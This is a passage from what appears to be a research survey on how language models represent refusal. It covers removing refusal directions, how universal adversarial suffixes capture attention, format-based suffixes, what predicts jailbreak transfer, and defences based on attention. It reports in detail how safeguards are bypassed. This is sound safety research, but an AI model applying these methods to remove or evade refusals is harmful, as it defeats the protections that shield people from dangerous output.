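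Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked at different reasons for refusing, including harm, missing information and abilities the model lacks. They computed 11 directions in each of three models. On Gemma 2 9B, two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, a direction computed from requests that treated the model as a person made it emphasize that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, which they used to find a small core of features shared between kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few kinds.

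Removal gave a less uniform result. On Llama 3 8B, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal reversed between 14% and 39% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 69.5% on that model and over 80% on the other two. The low figures are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' near-total success on the same Llama model, or with Joad and colleagues' own statement that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so its success partly supports the original claim.

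One direction can be enough to control refusal even though refusal involves several. Xie and colleagues trained a model to keep refusing while they removed the usual direction, which shows that at least some models can learn to refuse without it. A high score on the usual refusal direction therefore doesn't prove that refusal is intact, because an adversarial input may have suppressed another direction. This makes pushed compliance harder to establish.

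### Recent models and models that reason

Newer safety training might spread refusal more widely. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. "Abliteration" means editing a model's weights to remove refusal. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate on 972 harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's.

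The increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs only in the OLMo pair. On Gemma, the increase came from requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. Young concludes that resistance depends on the particular models and method, not just on how recent the model is. The search for each edit was limited, so a determined attacker might do better. Even if more refusal remained after an edit, that wouldn't prove that refusal uses more directions, because later layers could be compensating for the edit.

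In reasoning models, the decision to refuse can also form while the model writes out its reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, computed one direction from the template tokens before the reasoning and another from the reasoning itself. They tested each on 24 requests that all four of their models normally refused. The table shows how fully the edited models complied, as an average score from 0 to 1.

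| Model | Direction from template tokens | Direction from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Removing the refusal direction worked on all four models, but less reliably than on models that don't reason. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5–30%. Unfinished answers counted as zero, which lowers the compliance scores somewhat. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability.

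Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the written reasoning from that of the internal signal. They took 100 harmful requests that the Llama-based DeepSeek model always refused and pushed the model's residual stream away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning, 70% without any reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning during the push.

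Yang and colleagues then gave this new reasoning to the model without pushing its residual stream, and it complied with 48% of the requests. The reasoning therefore works partly like a prefix the model wrote for itself. They studied only one small model, but their results suggest that a refusal score taken before the reasoning begins can miss much of what determines the answer. An adversarial input could leave that score high and still prevent refusal by changing what the model writes next.

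## Universal suffixes and the model's attention

Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, but a suffix attack only adds text to the prompt. That text can affect later tokens only through attention, so researchers can trace the attack by following where the model attends.

### One suffix and eight attention heads

Arditi and colleagues studied one universal suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small Alibaba model. They chose 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding any text.

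At the last template token, the signal along the refusal direction was high for harmful requests with either no suffix or a random suffix. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the source of the drop. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and draw on earlier tokens in different patterns. They picked the eight heads that normally add most to the refusal direction. These heads attended mainly to the harmful request until the adversarial suffix was added, which shifted their attention mainly to the suffix and sharply reduced their contribution to the refusal direction.

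Because the suffix comes after the request, any harmfulness the model represented at the request's tokens is still there, but less of that information seems to reach the template tokens. This partly fits two of the four explanations. A harm probe at the end of the request would still detect the harm, as suppressed refusal predicts, but a probe at the last template token might not, as suppressed recognition predicts.

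Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Andy Zou and others, who found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be correct if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence for a general claim, but larger studies support the same conclusion. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They found that suffixes that pushed a model's activations further from its refusal direction tended to work on more requests they weren't made for.

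Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) also found this shift in attention. In *Attention Slipping*, they measured how much attention four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to a harmful request just before the first word of the answer, and divided it by the attention the same request received without an attack. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of suffix optimization to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix was the same length at both points, so the fall can't be due to the extra text diluting the model's attention.

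Hu and colleagues found a similar decline with two attacks that don't use gibberish. One surrounds the request with a readable scenario, and the other places many example conversations before it. They replaced part of the attack text with a filler character and then restored it in stages. As they restored more of the text, attention to the request fell and the attack succeeded more often.

### Blocking the path from the suffix

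Attention and refusal fall together in these measurements, but that doesn't show that the attack depends on the shift in attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this dependence directly on Gemma 2 2B, pairing their 1,200 suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with a harmful aim. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes and at most 0.35 as failures.

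Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix in every layer. Blocking the template tokens consistently made the attacks fail, but blocking the answer tokens did so only occasionally.

The model predictably refuses when the template tokens can't attend to the suffix, since this is close to having no suffix. But the attack failed even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix, so the suffix evidently has most of its effect before the model writes its first word.

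The path might only help the attack by making the model start its answer with an agreeable word. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test while forcing the answer to start with "Sure", or with neutral tokens such as spaces or punctuation. Blocking the path still defeated nearly every attack.

The researchers also started the model's reply with a full agreeable opening, which named the topic for most requests. With this opening in place, blocking the path defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffixes also made these openings more effective than a meaningless suffix did, although they had not been optimized to help once the opening was in place.

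A suffix therefore does more than force an agreeable first word. This may be why training a model to recover from harmful openings protects it less well against suffixes. The suffix could also keep suppressing refusal during the answer, or keep making the model more inclined to answer. The blocking experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

### Restoring a failed attack

Blocking showed that the template tokens were necessary. To test whether they were sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 pairs of runs, copying the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed run on the same request. In each pair, the failed run had either a random suffix or an adversarial one that didn't work.

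In most pairs, the failed attack succeeded after the patch. Extending the patch into the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly, and extending it further added little.

The patched prompt did not contain the working suffix, so no token of the answer could attend to it. The suffix could have contributed to these successes only through the activations at a handful of template tokens and perhaps the first words of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore call the mechanism shallow.

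### The dominance score

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still pass on very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what each token passes on. In one layer, the attention output $a$ at the last template token is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to:

$$a = \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_k A_{k,i}\, W_k\, h_i$$

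Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$, $A_{k,i}$ is the attention weight that head $k$ gives to that token, and $W_k$ is a matrix that the head applies to each $h_i$. As before, this leaves out some rescaling.

The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, is the part of the output that comes from the group, measured along the direction of the output:

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} c_i\big) \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

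The groups' scores add up to 1. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the suffix contributed $(3, 1)$, the request $(0, 1)$ and the remaining tokens $(1, 0)$. The output is then $(4, 2)$, and its squared length is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$. The suffix scores $(3 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 2)/20 = 0.7$, the request scores 0.1 and the remaining tokens score 0.2.

The score can also miss a group's contribution. Suppose instead that the suffix contributed $(5, 0)$, the request $(-1, 2)$ and the other tokens nothing. The output is again $(4, 2)$. The suffix now scores 1 and the request scores 0, yet the second number in the output comes entirely from the request. A group with a low dominance score did little to set the overall direction of the output, but it may still have contributed information.

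In one example, Ben-Tov and colleagues asked the model how to build a bomb. When they added an adversarial suffix, the request's score began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. Neither happened with a meaningless suffix.

They then compared adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests, averaging the dominance score over the upper half of the layers. The other kinds were random characters or words, trivia, style instructions, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and forceful instructions to agree and comply. The adversarial suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds. The instructions to agree are a handwritten attack that demands the same kind of opening the suffixes were optimized to produce, so aiming for an agreeable opening doesn't by itself explain the suffixes'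 high scores.

The adversarial suffixes were also unusually dominant on harmless requests. That makes them well suited to testing whether adversarial inputs carry a general harmfulness, but the comparison measured only dominance, not what the model wrote.

A suffix could defeat refusal by blocking the request's influence on the template tokens, by contributing something of its own, or both. The two effects are hard to separate in these measurements because each head has a fixed total of attention, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the request. An experimenter could separate them by removing the suffix and stopping the template tokens from attending to the request. If the model then answered harmful requests as readily as it does under attack, the suffix would not need to contribute anything of its own.

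### Dominance and universality

If suffixes work by capturing attention, those that capture more of it should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with 350 suffixes. They averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of harmful requests and compared that average with the share of the 741 requests on which the suffix succeeded.

The correlation was absent in the first and last layers and strongest in layers 18 to 21. At layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). A test with 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5 1.5B, another small model, gave 0.62 at layer 21.

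A moderate correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, so high dominance may be more a requirement for universality than a full explanation of it.

High dominance might also be a by-product of successful attacks. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the model refused. Suffixes that worked on more requests overall were still more dominant in these failed attempts. The relationship also held when they measured dominance on a single request chosen at random.

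The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 optimization runs and included intermediate versions saved along the way. Versions from the same run are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the confidence interval implies. Dominance also grew during optimization. If universality grew too, part of the correlation may only reflect differences between finished and unfinished suffixes.

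### Weakening the strongest attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used their account to design a defence. While the model processes a prompt, the defence finds the strongest 1% of attention from the template tokens to the user's text and reduces it to a tenth of its strength. It requires no training, and it doesn't depend on detecting whether the prompt contains a suffix.

They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts for each of three models. They also tested usefulness on MMLU and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures in the table are percentages.

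| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The starting rate is 60% for all three models because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of prompts with 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases. It doesn't measure how often suffixes work on these models in general. The attackers also made the suffixes without the defence in place, and suffixes optimized against it might do better.

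The large reduction supports the idea that these attacks depend on a small amount of very strong attention. But Hu and colleagues also reduced attack success by making strong attention connections stronger and weak ones weaker, which is nearly the opposite change. On attack prompts that had all succeeded before, the success rate fell to 51% on average, ranging from 28% to 75% across models. Usefulness on AlpacaEval fell by an average of 2.4 points.

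If both strengthening and weakening the strongest attention can defeat an attack, some of the benefit may come from changing the model to which the suffix was finely tuned. Weakening a random 1% of the connections would be a useful comparison. But general disruption probably doesn't fully explain Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, because their blocking experiment had already shown that attacks depend on this particular path.

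### What the suffix puts there

A suffix with a high dominance score could be contributing a general harmfulness, a signal to answer, or something that just takes the place of the request, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which. The correlation with universality held when they replaced the full attention output in their formula with one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. This suggests that the more universal suffixes contribute something similar. But a direction that separates success from failure could represent any of these three things.

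In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed evidence on content. They had language models write pairs of stories that differed in one concept, such as compassion versus cruelty, and used difference in means to find directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. They then made a separate suffix for each of 620 harmful requests on each of three models, and measured how the suffixes moved the state at the last template token.

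The results appear to support the idea that the suffixes carry a general harmfulness. On Qwen3-8B, one of the largest shifts was from refusing to help with bioweapons to helping with them, although the suffixes were made for all kinds of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the suffixes moved the model's state from "resisting mass harm to humanity" towards "assisting in human extinction".

The labels are less informative than they look. Many of the pairs contrast refusing something with doing it, so a general loss of refusal would register as a shift toward helping with bioweapons, even if the model's state had nothing to do with weapons. On Llama, the shift from inclusive to exclusive design ranked slightly above the shift toward human extinction, and the shift from guilt to innocence ranked just below it. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score on one concept may come from a related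 direction nearby. They compared each attacked request with the bare request, not with the same request plus a random suffix, so some of the shift may come from adding any gibberish.

They next tested whether these shifts matter to the attack. For each model, they took the five concepts with the largest shifts at one late layer and pushed the state at the last template token back toward the safe side. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 520 AdvBench requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

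| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, pushed toward safe concepts | Suffix, pushed in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

On Qwen, the push removed most of the attack's effect. Random pushes of the same size achieved about a third of this reduction, so part of it came from disturbing the model. On Llama, the reduction was smaller but almost entirely specific to the chosen concepts. On Gemma, the suffixes had little effect even without the push, and the push barely changed the result.

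The same push almost never made the models refuse harmless requests, with a highest rate of 0.6%, on Qwen. This suggests that the push doesn't force a refusal regardless of the request, and that the model under attack still had information about whether the request was harmful. If so, the result counts against the view that the attack suppresses the model's recognition of harm. The evidence is indirect, because the harmless requests had no suffix, and a low harmfulness score can mean a useless answer as well as a refusal.

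Scherbakov and colleagues also came close to testing carried harmfulness directly. They pushed the state for 100 harmless requests toward the harmful side, without any suffix, and the models nearly always gave substantive answers. But the judge only sorted the responses into refusals, requests for clarification, statements that the model couldn't help, and substantive answers, and didn't assess whether the substantive answers had become harmful.

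This study tested each suffix on the request it was made for, so even a clear result would apply to universal suffixes only with some caution.

### How the answer stays on the request

A successful suffix almost eliminates the request's dominance at the last template token, yet the model still answers that request, so information about the topic must reach it by some route.

The topic of the answer probably comes from the request itself, which is still in the prompt and which every token of the answer can attend to. The state at the template tokens might determine only whether the model answers, while later tokens take the topic from the request. This is an inference from how transformers work. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance at the last template token, and Hu and colleagues measured attention just before the first word of the answer, so neither study tracked attention to the request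 through the rest of the answer.

Hu and colleagues' explanation of their defence fits this inference. They suggest that sharpening sometimes concentrates attention even more on the attack text, leaving too little on the request for the model to give a relevant harmful answer. If they are right, a successful suffix would have to draw attention away from the request when the model would otherwise refuse, but leave enough on it afterwards for the answer to be relevant.

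Some information about the topic may also reach the template tokens despite the suffix. In the bomb example, the request's contribution faded only after the first several layers, and what those layers add to the residual stream can persist into later ones. The dominance score could also miss a contribution that specifies the topic without much effect on the output's overall direction, as in the second numerical example. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the score only for the last of several template tokens.

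An experimenter could test the first possibility by letting an attack proceed normally up to the template tokens and then stopping the answer's tokens from attending to the request. If the model still wrote a harmful answer but on no particular topic, the answer's tokens must normally get the topic by attending to the request. If the answer stayed on topic, the template tokens must already have contained the topic.

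The patching experiment can't settle this, because both runs in each pair had the same request. When a patched run produced a harmful answer on the right subject, the subject could have come from the copied activations or from the request. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the state that a suffix creates would also work for a different request. It would have to if the suffix carried a general harmfulness, but also if the suffix only suppressed refusal or pushed the model to comply, because none of these states would include a particular subject.

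## Suffixes learned from harmless text, and transfer between models

Attackers usually optimize a suffix on harmful requests, so harmfulness could get into the suffix from those requests. If a suffix made only from harmless text also weakens refusal, something other than harmful source text must explain why.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, learned suffixes from harmless text. (Wei Zhao, the lead author, is not from the group behind *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.) They collected harmless questions and answers in which every answer had the same style, either verse or numbered points, and had GPT-4 remove anything harmful. They optimized suffixes to make a model answer in that style, then attached them to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Some of the suffixes are text, and others are numbers fed straight into the model that don't correspond to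 any words, so nobody could type them into a chat.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Poem suffix (text) | Numbered-points suffix (text) | Poem suffix (numerical) | Numbered-points suffix (numerical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 67.8 | 3.8 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | not tested | 5.4 | 93.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.8 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 |
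| Vicuna 7B | not tested | not tested | 91.8 | 98.4 |

The numbered-points suffixes weakened refusal on both Llama models, but the poem suffixes barely did. Llama 2 answered none of the requests without a suffix. Mistral and Vicuna answered most requests with either style of suffix, but both have weaker safety training, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often these two models comply without a suffix.

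The poem suffixes did work on other harmless prompts, where Llama 2 wrote verse 87% of the time with the text suffix and 94% with the numerical one. Each figure comes from a single suffix, though, so a different poem suffix might do better.

The numbered-points result is strong evidence that an input can be universal without carrying harmfulness. No harmful text went into the suffix, and the optimization also discouraged any general harmfulness by rewarding harmless answers to harmless questions. Suffixes made from harmful text may work differently.

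### Which part dominates

Zhao and colleagues used the correlation measure from the work on image classifiers to explain why one style worked and the other didn't. They recorded Llama 2's final internal state, just before the answer, for the request alone, the numerical suffix alone, and both together. The combined state correlated more strongly with the request's state when the suffix was the poem one (0.95), and with the suffix's state when it was the numbered-points one (0.78).

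This may describe the outcome more than explain it. The final state determines the first word of the answer, so if Llama 2 is about to refuse both with and without the poem suffix, the two states should be similar for that reason alone. Repeating the measurement on harmless prompts, where both suffixes control the style, would show whether the poem suffix has little influence in general or only on harmful requests.

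Zhao and colleagues also made suffixes from harmful requests and answers, then attached them to harmless prompts. This comes close to testing the carried-harmfulness hypothesis. Several of the suffixes imposed a recognizable format. One text suffix made Llama 2 answer 77.8% of the AdvBench requests harmfully and produced bullet points on 78.4% of harmless prompts. A numerical suffix made answers resemble programs in BASIC, an old programming language. When asked for three tips for staying healthy, the model wrote a BASIC-style program that recommended a balanced diet.

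The printed answers contain unrequested formatting but no unrequested harm, which is evidence against the idea that the suffixes carry a general harmfulness. But Zhao and colleagues scored these answers only for format. They later filtered out harmful answers to build a training set and did not report how many they removed.

### Why a list might weaken refusal

A format's effect could come from training. Models may have learned that requests for lists should usually be answered, or they may associate numbered steps with harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect something like the second explanation, since many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions.

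The evidence is better for the first. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) separated the style instruction, such as "create a list of", from the harmful subject in 2,134 harmful requests. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full request than to the subject alone. This could be partly because a bare subject such as "chemical warfare agents" doesn't ask for anything. However, the increase was larger in models that paid more attention to the style words relative to the harmful ones, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the style phrases that increased harmful answers were also more common in the data used to teach the models to follow instructions.

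Xiao and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for the same style. After training on lists, the model answered harmful requests for lists more often, and training on poems had the same effect for poems. This suggests that poems failed on the Llama models in the earlier study because of what those models had learned, not because verse is inherently safer.

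Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on their harmless datasets. Before this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered none of the harmful requests. It answered 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless examples, 4.9% after poems and 72.7% after numbered points. After training on harmless answers in the two formats that had come from harmful suffixes, it answered 73.5% for repetitive text and 99.2% for BASIC programs.

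They suggest that the last two formats, BASIC and repetition, are more closely connected with harmfulness. But on GPT-3.5, numbered points had the largest effect of the three (99.0%), followed by BASIC (91.7%) and repetition (75.4%). A BASIC program about healthy eating also has no obvious connection to harm.

A learned association between a format and answering fits pushed compliance well. Neither study measured the refusal direction, so suppressed refusal remains possible. The format might also work much like a fixed opening, by getting the model to write the first item of a list where it would normally begin a refusal.

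### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

A suffix can transfer to new requests on the same model or to a different model. Images rarely transferred between models, but failure to transfer is weak evidence about the mechanism on its own. The properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't are better evidence.

One such property is the push away from the refusal direction $v$ that Ball and colleagues measured. They compared it with two other predictors on their four models. The push is

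$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

where $a_i$ is the state after request $i$ alone and $a_{ij}$ is the state after adding suffix $j$. The other predictors are the total size of the shift perpendicular to $v$ and how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.

The table shows how the odds of success (successes per failure) change when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A value of 2 means the odds double, and 0.5 means they halve.

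| Model | Push away from refusal | Shift in other directions | Request's own refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffixes from Llama 3.2, tried on Qwen2.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.28 |

The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, and suffixes made on Qwen worked too rarely on Llama 3.2 to show any significant pattern.

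Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. So a suffix made for one crime doesn't work mainly on similar crimes. This is consistent with the suffix having no specific goal, but it doesn't show that the suffix carries harmfulness.

These results support suppressed refusal most directly. If suffixes worked by adding a separate harmful state, one might expect larger shifts in other directions to help consistently, but they helped on two models and hurt on two. This test is crude because it combines every other direction into one measure, which could hide a small harmful component. Suppressed recognition also remains possible, since Ball and colleagues describe the refusal direction as capturing the model's representation of harmfulness.

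They also rewarded the push during optimization to test whether it has a causal effect. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and rewarding the push too strongly lowered the rate below where it started. The push seems to contribute to success, but this experiment gives little reason to think it is the whole mechanism.

### Harmful words losing their influence

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried to measure what a model relies on when it judges a request's intent. They added the words "This intent is" after the prompt and recorded what the model predicted next. They then removed one token at a time and counted a token as important if removing it changed the prediction a lot. This method doesn't use attention weights, so it provides a different kind of evidence from the attention capture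 described earlier.

Their main example is a request for bomb-making instructions. For Llama 2 7B, the words "bomb" and "build" accounted for 37% and 21% of the total importance. When a suffix optimized on that model was added, the suffix accounted for 63% and the two words for 7% and 8%. On the larger Llama 2 13B, the same suffix accounted for only 35% and the two words for 12% and 14%, and the model refused.

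The suffix's 63% share partly reflects its length. It had 19 tokens and the request had five, so per token the suffix was less important than the request. Length isn't the whole explanation, since swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share to 40% on the original model. A meaningless suffix of the same length would have been a useful control.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix stops the model from recognizing harmful intent, which would be suppressed recognition. But their measure shows only which tokens influence the prediction, not whether the model still recognizes the intent as harmful. The same pattern could occur if the suffix mainly reduced the influence of the harmful words on refusal.

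Lin and colleagues also argue that suffixes transfer poorly because they fit the original model too closely. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B worked on at most 3% of requests to two other Llama models, but on over 90% of requests to Vicuna and Mistral. The strength of the target model's safety training probably explains this difference better than closeness of fit does. The success rates count any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and Lin and colleagues don't say how often Vicuna and Mistral comply without a suffix.

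A larger comparison suggests that similarity between models does matter. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 models and 33 kinds of attack, most of them not optimized suffixes. They called two models similar if they tended to group the same harmless prompts together internally. For the most similar pairs, an attack's strength on one model was always a good predictor of whether it worked on the other. For less similar pairs, how well it predicted this varied.

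Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. The two models became more similar, and attacks on the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated. Attacks therefore seem to depend partly on how a model represents text in general, and not only on its safety training. This result is consistent with all four explanations.

### Text that imitates a steering vector

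A more direct way to test whether a text has a fixed internal effect is to choose the effect first and then look for text that produces it. Akar (2026) did this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. Akar used one that made models answer in German and another that was the refusal direction with its sign reversed. For each vector, Akar optimized suffixes so that the states at the template tokens would match those the vector produces.

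Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. Intuitively, prompts consist of separate tokens, so they reach only scattered points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost never lands exactly on one of them. The proof doesn't rule out prompts that come close to a steered state, which can be enough to change behaviour.

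Akar made each suffix using about 20 prompts, then tested it on new prompts and on related models. The figures are the percentage of answers in German and the percentage that a safety classifier labeled harmful.

| Model the suffix was made on | German, new prompts | German, other models | Harmful, new prompts | Harmful, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73 | 65 and 5 | 32 | 9 and 0 |
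| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 95 and 60 | 59 | 32 and 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 95 | 36 | 5 |

Without any suffix, the main models gave harmful answers to between 4.5% and 13.6% of the requests. A single suffix can weaken refusal across new requests on the same model, but the effect mostly disappeared on other models. Each figure is based on only 20 to 30 prompts.

The suffixes were optimized only to imitate a change along the refusal direction, with no reward for harmful answers, yet they worked on many kinds of request. This supports the view that suppressing refusal is enough to explain why they work, although the refusal direction may partly represent harm.

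Models avoided refusing much more often than they gave harmful answers. On new prompts, between 64% and 100% of answers contained no refusal phrase. Similarly, adding the steering vector directly to Gemma 2 2B at the template tokens removed refusal phrases from 82% of answers but made only 50% harmful.

It is less certain that a suffix has the same internal effect across prompts. Akar tracked the match with the target only on the prompts used to make each suffix, and recorded only the answers on new prompts and other models. A further test with German gives some indirect evidence of a common effect. Akar took 30 suffixes, each made for one prompt, measured how each changed the model's state, and averaged the changes. Adding the average to the model's state produced German answers 80% of the time, compared with 63% when each prompt received the change from its own suffix. Evidently the suffixes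 had an effect in common, and averaging removed some of the prompt-specific differences. Akar didn't repeat this test for refusal.

Text can also stop refusal without changing the model's state the way the steering vector does. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers before the real request. As the examples prevented refusal more often, the model's state moved further from the steered state. A long prompt would change the state anyway, and they didn't compare these prompts with equally long harmless ones. But the result is a reason not to assume that every input that stops refusal has the same internal effect as removing the refusal direction.

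The German suffix transferred even better when Akar had another language model rewrite it as readable text halfway through the optimization. On Gemma 2 9B, the unreadable suffix produced German answers 5% of the time, and the rewritten one 100% of the time. This would be expected if the rewritten text conveyed an instruction that both models recognized. The same step didn't help the refusal suffix, which produced harmful answers on that model at most 5% of the time on new requests from many categories. If the refusal suffix expressed a general harmfulness that models recognize as they recognize an instruction to write German, it should have transferred better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because safety training teaches models to resist harmful instructions but not instructions to write German.

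## Separate signals for harm and refusal

Much of the evidence that suffixes suppress refusal comes from readings along the refusal direction, which may partly represent harm. A suffix that lowers such a reading may have suppressed refusal itself or kept the model from registering the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests disguised by encodings, points out that refusal rates don't distinguish these cases either. A model that registers the harm but doesn't act on it needs a better link between recognizing harm and refusing, while a model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data. The researchers tried to distinguish the cases with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

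Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, approached the problem through requests that models handle wrongly.

### Requests that models get wrong

A safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so most prompts can't show whether an internal signal tracks harm or refusal. The exceptions can. Zhao and colleagues collected plain requests, with no attack added, for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They used harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered as two reference groups. Then they took harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which reference group each resembled more. One of their scores for a state $h$ is

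$$s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}\big)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average state of a reference group at the same token. A positive score means that the state looks more like that of a refused harmful request.

| Request | At the last request token, resembles | At the last template token, resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
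| Harmless, but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The states group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and the last request token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

They raise an objection to this themselves, which is that the model might misjudge some requests. If it ends up judging a harmful request to be harmless, the state at the last template token would resemble that of a harmless request even if that token still encodes harm. There would then be only one signal, which the model revises between the last request token and the last template token. Alarming words in a request could also produce the grouping at the last request token, much as they can inflate a probe's accuracy.

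Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show that the two do different things.

### The reply inversion test

The test that is meant to separate them changes what the model has to say. Zhao and colleagues put a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word of refusal, the reverse of the usual pattern. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

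| Request | Nothing changed | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

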